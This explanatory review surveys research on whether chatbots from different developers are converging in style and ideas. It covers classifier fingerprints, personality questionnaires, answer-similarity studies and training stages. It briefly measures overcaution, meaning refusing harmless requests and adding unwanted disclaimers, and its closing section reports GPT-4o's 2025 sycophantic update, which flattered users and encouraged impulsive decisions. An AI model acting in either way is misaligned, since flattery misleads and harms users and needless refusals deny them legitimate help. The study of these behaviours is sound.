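None of these papers measures tone or character, so applying them to personality is an inference. The main reason to expect models to become alike is that every developer can easily change style. Improving a model's mathematics may take new data, new methods and a great deal of computing power, which some companies have more of than others. Longer answers, more headings or a friendlier opening may take only a short instruction to the model or some additional post-training. Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick show how far a developer can vary a model's style.

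In the worked example's terms, every developer's productivity in style is probably close to 1, and improving style takes little effort. Both conditions push developers toward the same profile, so developers with very different strengths in coding could converge in style. Arena's category scores can't show whether they have, since a model can be strong in creative writing with almost any personality.

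The tastes of the crowd matter as well. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study platforms that choose which AI model to offer to different groups of users. When one group is large enough, all the platforms offer the model it likes best. This is certain to be an equilibrium if the group's share of users is at least:

1 − 1/(1 + 2Γ/ρ)

Here ρ is that model's smallest lead over any alternative among the large group, and Γ is the largest difference between the model and any alternative among everyone else. If ρ and Γ are equal, a group with two-thirds of users is enough.

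Fradkin and colleagues' estimates of arena voters' tastes give a rough idea of what this could mean for style. About 91% of voters prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers, so platforms could all settle on longer answers even if the choice mattered up to five times as much to the minority. About 46% dislike emojis, so platforms would be certain to all settle on using them only if the choice mattered no more than about 0.6 times as much to that minority as to the rest. Convergence is therefore much more likely on length than on emojis. The comparison is loose because an arena pools everyone's votes instead of letting each group go to its own platform. A leaderboard built for varied tastes might come closer to that.

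Style control lowers the weight, w, that length and formatting carry in the contest, which weakens the pull toward a common style. Traits it leaves out, such as agreeing with the user, keep their full weight and are just as easy to change.

The inference is weakest where developers care about a model's character for its own sake. In the contest that Raman and colleagues describe, competitors give up only effort. But a company that wants its model to admit uncertainty or contradict users also gives up something it values when it trains those habits away, even if the training costs almost nothing. A rival without that aim has no such loss, and in the theory, a lasting difference in what competitors must give up keeps them from converging. Cheap training methods allow all developers to adopt the same personality, but whether they do also depends on how far each is willing to fall on the leaderboard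 to keep its own.

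## Do models from different developers still have distinct personalities?

Models from different developers still write answers that differ recognisably in length, layout, directness and caution, and software trained on those answers can usually identify which model wrote a given text. These differences don't rule out convergence, because the models may have been further apart a year or two ago. The few comparisons that span successive releases show some models moving closer together on one trait while others move apart.

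### Six models on the same 500 prompts

Findeis and colleagues gave 500 English prompts from arena users to six models from five developers. They compared each answer with GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt, using the strength measure they had applied to votes. A positive number means a model shows a trait more often than GPT-4o does.

| Compared with GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 |
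|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More bold and italic text | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.51 | −0.65 |
| More verbose | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| More headings, lists and other structure | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.51 | −0.12 |
| More concise | −0.42 | −0.39 | −0.41 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.34 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.17 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

The differences are large. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.1 wrote long answers full of bold text, while GPT-5 wrote shorter and much plainer ones. Grok 4 was as wordy as the first two but used "I", "we" and "you" far more often. The table exaggerates the variety, though, because it shows only the five traits that differed most. Strength measures how often one answer exceeds another on a trait, not by how much, so two models with the same score for length can still write answers of different lengths.

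The developer's name is a poor guide to these traits. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, both come from OpenAI, but their scores for bold and italics differ by 1.16, close to the widest gap in the table (1.36, between Mistral's model and GPT-5). Google's model and Mistral's are nearly identical on everything except pronouns. Even versions of the same model can differ in style. In an example from Findeis and colleagues, the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT uses more bold text and emojis than the version OpenAI offers to programmers.

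All six models are newer than GPT-4o, and five of them are wordier and more structured than it, which are traits arena voters were rewarding in 2024. This fits the idea that developers followed the votes. But the comparison leaves out each developer's earlier models. Google's 2024 model may already have been wordier than GPT-4o, in which case the difference wouldn't show a change in Google's style. GPT-5 is also less wordy and less structured than GPT-4o, although OpenAI had tested it on the arena.

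### Beyond layout

Length and bold text are the most visible part of a model's personality but probably not the most important. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues studied how ten models treat users by running 48,540 simulated conversations. An AI judge checked each conversation for specific behaviours that experts consider good or bad for users. Experts then reviewed a sample of these judgements, and their majority view matched the judge's 83.3% of the time.

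The models differed much more in restraint than in helpfulness. The best and worst were 15.9 percentage points apart on showing desirable behaviours and 38.6 points apart on avoiding undesirable ones. One unusual model can produce a wide gap between best and worst, and some of these behaviours may reflect ability as much as character. Still, a gap of 38.6 points makes it unlikely that all chatbots now treat their users alike.

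The pattern may arise because users notice help immediately, which gives every developer the same signal about it. The harm in an answer that does a student's homework may take weeks to appear, so a single vote can't reflect it. Developers would then be freer to differ on restraint, or to neglect it. The ten models did share a weakness here. They supported users' own learning in only 45.9% of the relevant checks, and avoided undermining it in only 16.3%.

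### Can software tell which model wrote a text?

Another approach is to test whether the models' answers can be told apart at all, without using a list of traits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

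To find out what gave the models away, they altered the answers and trained new classifiers on what was left:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
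| Summarised in one paragraph by another model | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Models differ in the words they use often, such as "certainly" and "overall" for GPT-4o and "based on" and "according to" for Claude. Formatting alone identified the model nearly three times in four. But the differences go beyond wording and layout, since most of them remained after translation and some remained after the text was summarised, probably because the models also included different content.

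Telling models how to write made them only slightly harder to identify. In a test with four small open-weight models, a classifier identified which one wrote an ordinary answer 96.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 93.0% when Sun and colleagues asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text. A short instruction can remove the differences in length and layout that users notice most, but a classifier can still tell the models apart by other features.

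Researchers have since found similar fingerprints in other kinds of writing. *Beyond Via* (2026) applied the method to academic abstracts and recognised text from GPT models fairly accurately, although its classifier often mistook human writing for a model's. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) gave models no topic and found that each family favoured its own subjects. Within literature, Meta's Llama models tended to write fantasy, which OpenAI's open-weight models rarely wrote. Within education, Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

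### What a fingerprint can't show

High classifier accuracy proves that models aren't identical, but it is a poor measure of how different they are. Suppose two models differ in answer length, warmth and confidence, and a year later the only difference left is that one opens every answer with "Certainly". A good classifier would score 100% both times. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a classifier identified which of five models had written a piece of code 95.4% of the time. Code leaves little room for warmth or flattery, so a model can be easy to identify without having much of a personality in the ordinary sense.

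A classifier also can't detect what all the models lack. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes a consensus that there is no single "AI language", and that ChatGPT and Gemini each have a default style, much as people do. But it also notes that models can't imitate some kinds of people, either because the training data doesn't include them or because developers have deliberately trained those voices out. If every developer removes the same voices, the models can be perfectly distinguishable and still cover a narrower range than human writers do.

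Sun and colleagues tried to measure resemblance. They added a sixth model, Microsoft's Phi-4, then left out one model at a time, trained a classifier on the other five, and used it to classify the missing model's answers. It attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's answers to GPT-4o, and it most often chose GPT-4o for Claude and Gemini too. This suggests but doesn't prove that several developers' models clustered around OpenAI's in 2024, because the classifier had to choose among five wrong models, and GPT-4o may simply have been the most average of them.

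### Post-training can separate models or merge them

Votes can affect a model's manner only during post-training. Sun and colleagues tested the four small models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral before and after that stage. The classifier identified the untuned versions 87.3% of the time and the finished ones 96.3% of the time. For Meta's and Alibaba's models alone, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 97.8%. These increases are approximate because untuned models continue web text instead of answering questions, so the two versions were given different prompts. But post-training as these developers practised it in 2024 clearly didn't erase the differences between their models.

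Post-training on shared data made the models harder to tell apart. The researchers trained untuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. The classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also trained two copies of an untuned Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

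In these experiments, a model's manner depended far more on its training examples than on which company had pretrained it. Models from different developers could therefore quickly lose their distinct personalities if they were trained on the same material. Leaderboard votes might be such material, but they only rank answers. The models in the experiments imitated complete answers, which probably transmit a style more strongly. The result is at least as consistent with convergence caused by developers training on the same popular chatbot's outputs, which has nothing to do with leaderboards.

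### Why questionnaires mislead

Psychologists measure personality by asking people to rate statements about themselves, and many researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models from 49 families on the Big Five, the standard set of human personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Differences between models accounted for just 3% of the variance in scores.

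That figure may be weak evidence of convergence, because the test doesn't seem to measure five separate traits in language models. Four of the five were nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. When Zierahn and colleagues compared untuned models with their instruction-tuned versions, the tuning seemed to shift scores toward socially desirable traits. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* reports a similar bias in seven models, which described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did. The low variance may mean only that developers have all trained their models to describe themselves favourably.

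The problem may be that these questions were written for humans. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. Contreras then collected 2,500 of the models' responses to ordinary requests. Three AI judges rated all of these responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

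The questionnaire answers fell into five traits. The table shows how well the models' self-descriptions and the AI judges' ratings each matched what people thought of the same models. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no match.

| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
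| Guardedness (cautious, refuses more) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers, offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity is a partial exception to this mismatch because self-descriptions correlated with people's ratings, although with only 25 models even that correlation could be due to chance. Self-described verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

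Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) takes an opposing view. It describes a study of 18 models and concludes that tests can reliably measure a chatbot's personality. In psychology, however, a reliable test is one that gives consistent results, and a consistent test doesn't necessarily measure behaviour. The questionnaire Contreras wrote was also highly reliable, with models describing themselves in much the same way every time, but those descriptions were mostly uninformative.

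The human ratings are more useful than the questionnaire. If every model behaved alike, ratings from one half of the raters would not match those from the other half. For guardedness they matched fairly well, with an estimated reliability of 0.62, so people reading ordinary answers could see lasting differences in how cautious the models were. For verbosity and deference, the estimated reliability was only 0.31. Some of the differences that a classifier finds easily may be hard for users to notice.

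AI judges also seem to perceive verbosity differently from people. Their ratings followed word count much more closely (0.87) than human ratings did (0.44). A comparison that relies on an AI judge, such as the one with 500 arena prompts, may therefore overstate how different two models feel to a reader when the main difference is that one writes more.

### Are they closer than they used to be?

Suppose three developers' models score 2, 4 and 6 for verbosity on a seven-point scale. The gaps between pairs are 2, 2 and 4, which average about 2.7. If their successors score 5, 6 and 7, the average gap is half that, and the models have converged even if a classifier can still identify all three. If the successors score 3, 5 and 7, every model has become wordier but the gaps haven't changed. To measure a trend in personality, researchers need to repeat this calculation for many traits, using the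 same prompts and the same judge for both generations. They also need the older models or their saved answers, and developers regularly retire old models.

None of the studies above does this, but *Measuring Personality Drift Across LLM Model Versions*, a small June 2026 comparison by an unnamed team, comes closer because it includes successive releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The team gave each model 30 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers from 1 to 7 on eight traits. They used Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference and called average differences of at least one point significant, a rule of thumb rather than a statistical test.

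| Compared with Claude Opus 4.6 | Differences of at least one point |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.1 less willing to recommend action |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4 less willing to recommend action |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 less direct, 1.0 less willing to recommend action |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5 less direct |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |

Google's models seem to have moved toward Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to open with caveats where Opus 4.6 opened with an answer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not do this to a notable degree. Opus 4.8 was more cautious about recommending action than Opus 4.6, which put it within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 on that trait. Both changes look like convergence, but GPT-5.5 was further from Opus 4.6 than GPT-5.4 Mini was. GPT-5.4 Mini is a smaller model, however, and not a direct predecessor of GPT-5.5.

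The method probably hides some real differences, because every model received the same system prompt. The team found Opus 4.6 and 4.7 almost indistinguishable, even though Anthropic's guide to the newer model lists seven changes in its behaviour. A Google model also judged Google's models, and AI judges can favour related models. The comparison shows that individual models change noticeably from one version to the next, but 30 prompts and a handful of releases are too few to establish an industry-wide trend.

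The 2024 and 2025 studies also suggest that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remained easy to tell apart, even as their styles changed. In the answers that Sun and colleagues collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote plainly, often without bold text or headers, while GPT-4o was detailed and heavily formatted. A generation later, in the comparison by Findeis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 used slightly more formatting than GPT-4o, and GPT-5 used far less. The prompts and methods differed, so the sizes of these gaps aren't comparable. But Claude appears to have moved toward the style that voters reward while OpenAI's models moved away from it.

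## Why do different models give similar answers?

Models from different developers give similar answers mainly because they pretrain on much of the same text, and some developers then tune them on answers written by other chatbots. Most of the similarity in ideas seems to appear before developers train models on preference data, so leaderboard votes probably explain little of it. Votes may have done more to make models sound alike, but most research on similarity measures what models write about rather than their tone.

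### The artificial hivemind

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, such as a request for a social media page's motto. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, and each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness.

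To compare the answers, the researchers used an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a long list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, with each list treated as an arrow in space. If each text had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (5, 0) would have 15/25, or 0.6.

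The average similarity between answers from two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues give these figures as percentages, but a similarity of 71% doesn't mean that two models share 71% of their words or ideas.

Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto, which is less surprising because both come from Alibaba. In the most famous example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time. Their 1,250 answers seemed to form two groups on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

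### What survived the reanalysis

To interpret their similarity scores, Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a reference, and these typically score about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher because they share a subject.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tried a harder comparison. They used answers from 43 of the original models and looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They found these pairs in two ways:

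| How they identified different ideas | Typical similarity | Pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping the embeddings | 0.72 | 32% |
| Labels from Claude Fable 5, which read only the text | 0.70 | 20% |

The lowest average scores between models in the original study are therefore about what two different ideas would score, while the highest are clearly above that. Some of the original effect survives, since 61% of the original pairs scored above 0.8 in one test, two to three times the rate for different ideas. But those pairs came from one model answering the same request repeatedly, so they are better evidence that a single model repeats itself than that different models give similar answers.

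Schaeffer and colleagues did not find the two groups of time metaphors when they collected 750 new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, followed by many rarer images. These shares total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In the original data, 90.2% of answers used a river and 3.3% used weaving.

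This correction hardly makes the models look more varied, because one idea dominates even more than the two-group description suggested. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The models can still produce the rarer ideas. Asking for the work of a poet known for startling imagery cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

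Another of the original statistics looks different when compared with a baseline. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and found that they came from about eight models on average. That number would be one if every model wrote in a completely distinct way, and about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is closer to one, which fits the finding that software can usually identify which model wrote a text.

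### Are people any more varied?

People have also called time a river since antiquity. Researchers can't show that models are unusually alike without human answers to the same requests, and neither of these studies has them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from paid workers but suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with answers that volunteers wrote for OpenAssistant, an open collection of conversations. The researchers gave 23 open-weight models the same 390 requests in 13 languages. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two different people. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque.

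That gap of 0.093 is real but moderate, and it may partly reflect length and style, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. When Davey and colleagues cut all the answers to 500 characters, a single model's answers still varied less than people's did. They didn't repeat this check for pairs of different models.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids both embeddings and differences in length. It asked 105 models to name one example from each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and also to "pick a word". Each model answered every prompt up to eight times. Two answers counted as the same only if the words matched, ignoring small differences such as plurals and spelling variants.

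When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. They answered "hammer" for a tool just as often, and "rose" for a flower 92% of the time. For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single word made up at least 80% of all answers. When models could pick any English word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Oak was just as dominant when models could answer at any length, so the one-word limit didn't cause the agreement on trees.

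Even the exceptions were alike. When models didn't name ketchup as a condiment, they named mustard 91% of the time.

Parikh compared 20 of the categories with a survey in which American students listed as many examples of each as they could. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, but only 36% of the students' first responses. When listing trees, 31% of the students put oak first. The comparison is imperfect because the students were writing a list and the survey dates from about 2004. But the gap appeared in 18 of the 20 categories and is too large for either problem to explain easily.

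### Has the likeness grown?

None of these results shows a change over time. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) studied three years of model releases, using the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. The variety of responses fell by a statistically significant amount over that period. The researchers call their analysis preliminary, and it relies on embedding similarity, so some of the fall could come from a more uniform writing style.

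Parikh tracked how conventional each model's choices were, using a measure called surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(share of other models' answers that match)

An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other models' answers match it, and 3 bits if an eighth of them do. A small adjustment keeps the score finite for answers that no other model gave. Each model's score is the average over all its answers, so a lower score means more conventional choices.

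OpenAI's models became more conventional, falling from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's Gemini models, xAI's Grok models and the Qwen models also became more conventional. Claude models did too until Opus 4.5, which scored 1.00, the lowest of all 105 models. Several later Claude models moved away from the common answers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 1.98.

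The overall trend is weaker than these examples suggest. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large models only with large ones, the decline across all six major developers was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that models' answers are becoming more similar in content is therefore mixed, though several of the largest developers have moved in that direction.

### Likeness appears early in training

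If votes made the models' ideas alike, the similarity should appear mainly during preference training, when developers train models on comparisons of answers. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* on OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two families of open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. The stages are instruction tuning, preference training, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check.

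Fortier and colleagues gave each copy the 100 *Artificial Hivemind* requests and compared the 50 answers it gave to each. After instruction tuning, average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests, and many answers read like paraphrases of one another. The later stages increased similarity only modestly. The pattern held for both families and for small and large models.

Their measure shows how much one model repeats itself, though, and two models could each repeat a different idea. Parikh provides the missing comparison by measuring how often copies from each stage gave the most common answer among the 105 models:

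| Model | Before tuning | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Instruction tuning made the largest difference in all three cases. Preference training moved the OLMo models slightly closer to the common answers and Tülu slightly further away.

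Part of the first jump comes from models learning to answer questions at all, since an untuned model may continue the text instead. To avoid this problem, Parikh looked at the probabilities that untuned models assigned to about six popular answers in each category. The models ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Instruction tuning didn't raise that share in the large OLMo model. The model apparently already favored oak before tuning, and tuning made it give that answer more often.

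### The sandwich experiment

Fortier and colleagues also tested whether instruction tuning could give a model a new favourite idea. They took an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and tuned it on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test subjects (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images the team expected for them. The model had only learned how to present a metaphor, but it still favoured one image for every subject except hope.

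They then repeated the tuning with one extra example for each subject. When the example used the image that the model already favoured, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. Examples with food metaphors had no effect. After tuning on an example that described time as a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon, the model still described time as a river.

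From this, the researchers concluded that instruction tuning can strengthen existing tendencies but can't introduce new ones. Their follow-up suggests a weaker conclusion. The model learned a food metaphor when they put five to seven copies of it into the training data, which is fewer than one example in a hundred. A developer that trains on large amounts of another chatbot's writing could easily repeat a favourite image that often. So the experiment shows that models learn some ideas from much less training than others, but not that instruction tuning can't teach new ones.

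### What untuned models already share

Fortier and colleagues then looked for the same favourites in three models that had received no instruction tuning. They asked each one to complete a sentence beginning "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". With only this prompt, Llama gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might, the answers became much more uniform. The table shows each model's most common image and how often it appeared:

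| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Models from three different developers connected doubt with shadows and language with bridges before anyone had tuned them to please users. Pretraining on similar text is the obvious explanation, but it doesn't account for everything in the table. Two of the three untuned models favoured a thief for time, while finished models overwhelmingly choose a river. Later training may therefore sometimes determine which of several familiar ideas becomes standard, rather than only strengthening each model's first choice.

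Models also don't simply repeat the most common words in their training text. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but models almost never name it as a vegetable. Parikh compared the answers given in each of 96 categories and found that the most popular answer was also the most common word in only 14. Fortier and colleagues likewise found in a preliminary analysis that frequency in pretraining text couldn't predict which metaphors would dominate. It remains unclear why similar text leads so many models to the same choice.

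An untuned model can pick up tendencies from chatbot text as well as from human writing. The web now contains a great deal of chatbot text, and developers may add conversations to the pretraining data on purpose. Fortier and colleagues suggest this as one reason Qwen3 needed less prompting to give uniform answers.

### How much does preference training add?

Other researchers give preference training a larger role. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of OLMo 3 7B through 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, coding and questions about values. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Think version reasons first. They measured how much of the untuned model's variety in meaning each stage removed:

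| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |

Preference training caused about a third of the total loss of variety in the Instruct version but very little in the Think version, although both went through the same kinds of training. The two versions differed mainly in their data. The Think version learned from the answers of just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and this removed most of its variety before preference training began. The Instruct version learned from a broader mix of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of data largely determines where in training variety disappears.

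Some of that variety was not worth keeping because it consisted of wrong answers. An AI judge also preferred the stories from both finished versions to the untuned model's more than 97% of the time, although the finished versions' stories were more formulaic.

Mingyi Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026) names preference training as the primary cause of similar answers. It compares three stages of Zephyr, an open model built on Mistral 7B, using 200 questions. Before tuning, the model's ten answers to a question formed an average of 9.28 distinct groups. That number fell to 8.63 after instruction tuning and to 8.01 after preference training, so the two stages reduced variety by almost the same amount. The evidence for singling out preference training is the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group. That share rose from zero to 1.5% after instruction tuning and to 4% after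 preference training, but 4% of 200 questions is only eight. The figures better support the view that both stages contributed than the view that preference training was the main cause.

These studies suggest that preference training often reduces variety, but instruction tuning usually reduces it at least as much. They can't fully separate the effects of the methods from those of the data, since each stage uses different examples. They also follow small and medium-sized open models, and the largest companies don't publish copies of their models from each stage.

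Pretraining may make it easy for models to give similar answers, but it doesn't determine how similar those answers are, and a developer's later choices can matter a lot. DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 on the same pretrained model, but they scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits in the census. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while V3.2 did so in only seven categories. Much of the difference comes from how widely V3.2 varies between attempts, since the gap shrank when Parikh asked both models for their most likely answers.

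### Learning from other chatbots

Buying or generating example answers from a chatbot is much cheaper for developers than paying people to write them. Training one model on another's outputs is often called distillation. It is a likely cause of the similarity between models, since Sun and colleagues made two companies' models nearly indistinguishable by tuning both on the same ChatGPT conversations.

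Training on another model's answers, known as distillation, is easy to confirm in open models. OLMo 3 Instruct learned from answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, according to Karouzos and colleagues. Distillation is harder to measure in closed models. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) used adversarial prompts to find models that would misstate their identity, and also compared models' answers. It found high levels of apparent distillation in most of the models it tested, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions.

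Those results are at most weak evidence of distillation, because two models can give similar answers without either having learned from the other, and some prompts encouraged role-playing, which could cause a model to give a false name. Still, the untuned models showed more signs of distillation than the finished ones, as would be expected if chatbot text had entered the pretraining data. The difference also suggests that a developer's own later training can make a model more distinctive.

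The word "serendipity" is a small example of how a habit might spread. Parikh asked each stage of the large OLMo model to pick a word about 200 times. The untuned model never chose "serendipity". After instruction tuning it was the most common choice, at 14%. It fell to 7% after preference training and 2% after reinforcement learning, so in this case preference training made the model less like the others. The instruction-tuning data included made-up examples of a tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity". That is only a correlation, and two smaller models trained on open data never picked the word.

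### Shared preferences and AI judges

Developers may also train their models on similar preference data. Zephyr's developers trained it on UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 comparisons. The preference data for OLMo 3 included pairs of answers judged by a GPT model. If several developers rely on the same collection or the same judge, training will push their models in a similar direction, even if none of the developers ever looked at Arena.

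AI judges could narrow the range of ideas in models' answers if they favour one of several equally good answers. To test this, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from reward models and AI judges. The scores matched human ratings less well when people rated the answers about equally. For example, if a reward model scores a river metaphor above an equally popular thief metaphor, a model trained on those scores will learn to write about rivers.

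But the test doesn't prove that this happens. When answers are similar in quality, even a good judge's scores will match human ratings less closely, because there is less real difference to detect. Jiang and colleagues also didn't train any models on the scores or check whether different judges favoured the same ideas. They don't settle why models give similar answers, but mention shared data and training examples written by chatbots as possible causes.

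Shared preferences are a plausible cause, but there is little direct evidence for this. The studies of training stages followed models one at a time, so they can't show whether different models would become more alike after training on the same comparisons.

### Approval without a leaderboard

A developer's own users can shape a model's personality in the same way arena voters might. The clearest example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI intended the update to make the default personality "feel more intuitive and effective", according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Instead, the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

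OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in more detail. The company trains its models with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added another based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes approve of an answer because it is agreeable. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

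Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users, which included side-by-side comparisons of answers much like those on crowd-preference leaderboards. None of OpenAI's launch checks tested for sycophancy, and the company chose to trust the users' reaction over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

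By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat personality problems as a reason to stop a launch, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to offer several default personalities, because a single default can't suit everyone.

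OpenAI did not name a public leaderboard as a cause in either of its accounts. It had its own users, comparisons and reasons to want approval. Closing Arena would therefore not remove the pressure to please people, at least for developers with popular chatbots. A smaller developer with fewer users may depend more on Arena votes to learn what people prefer.

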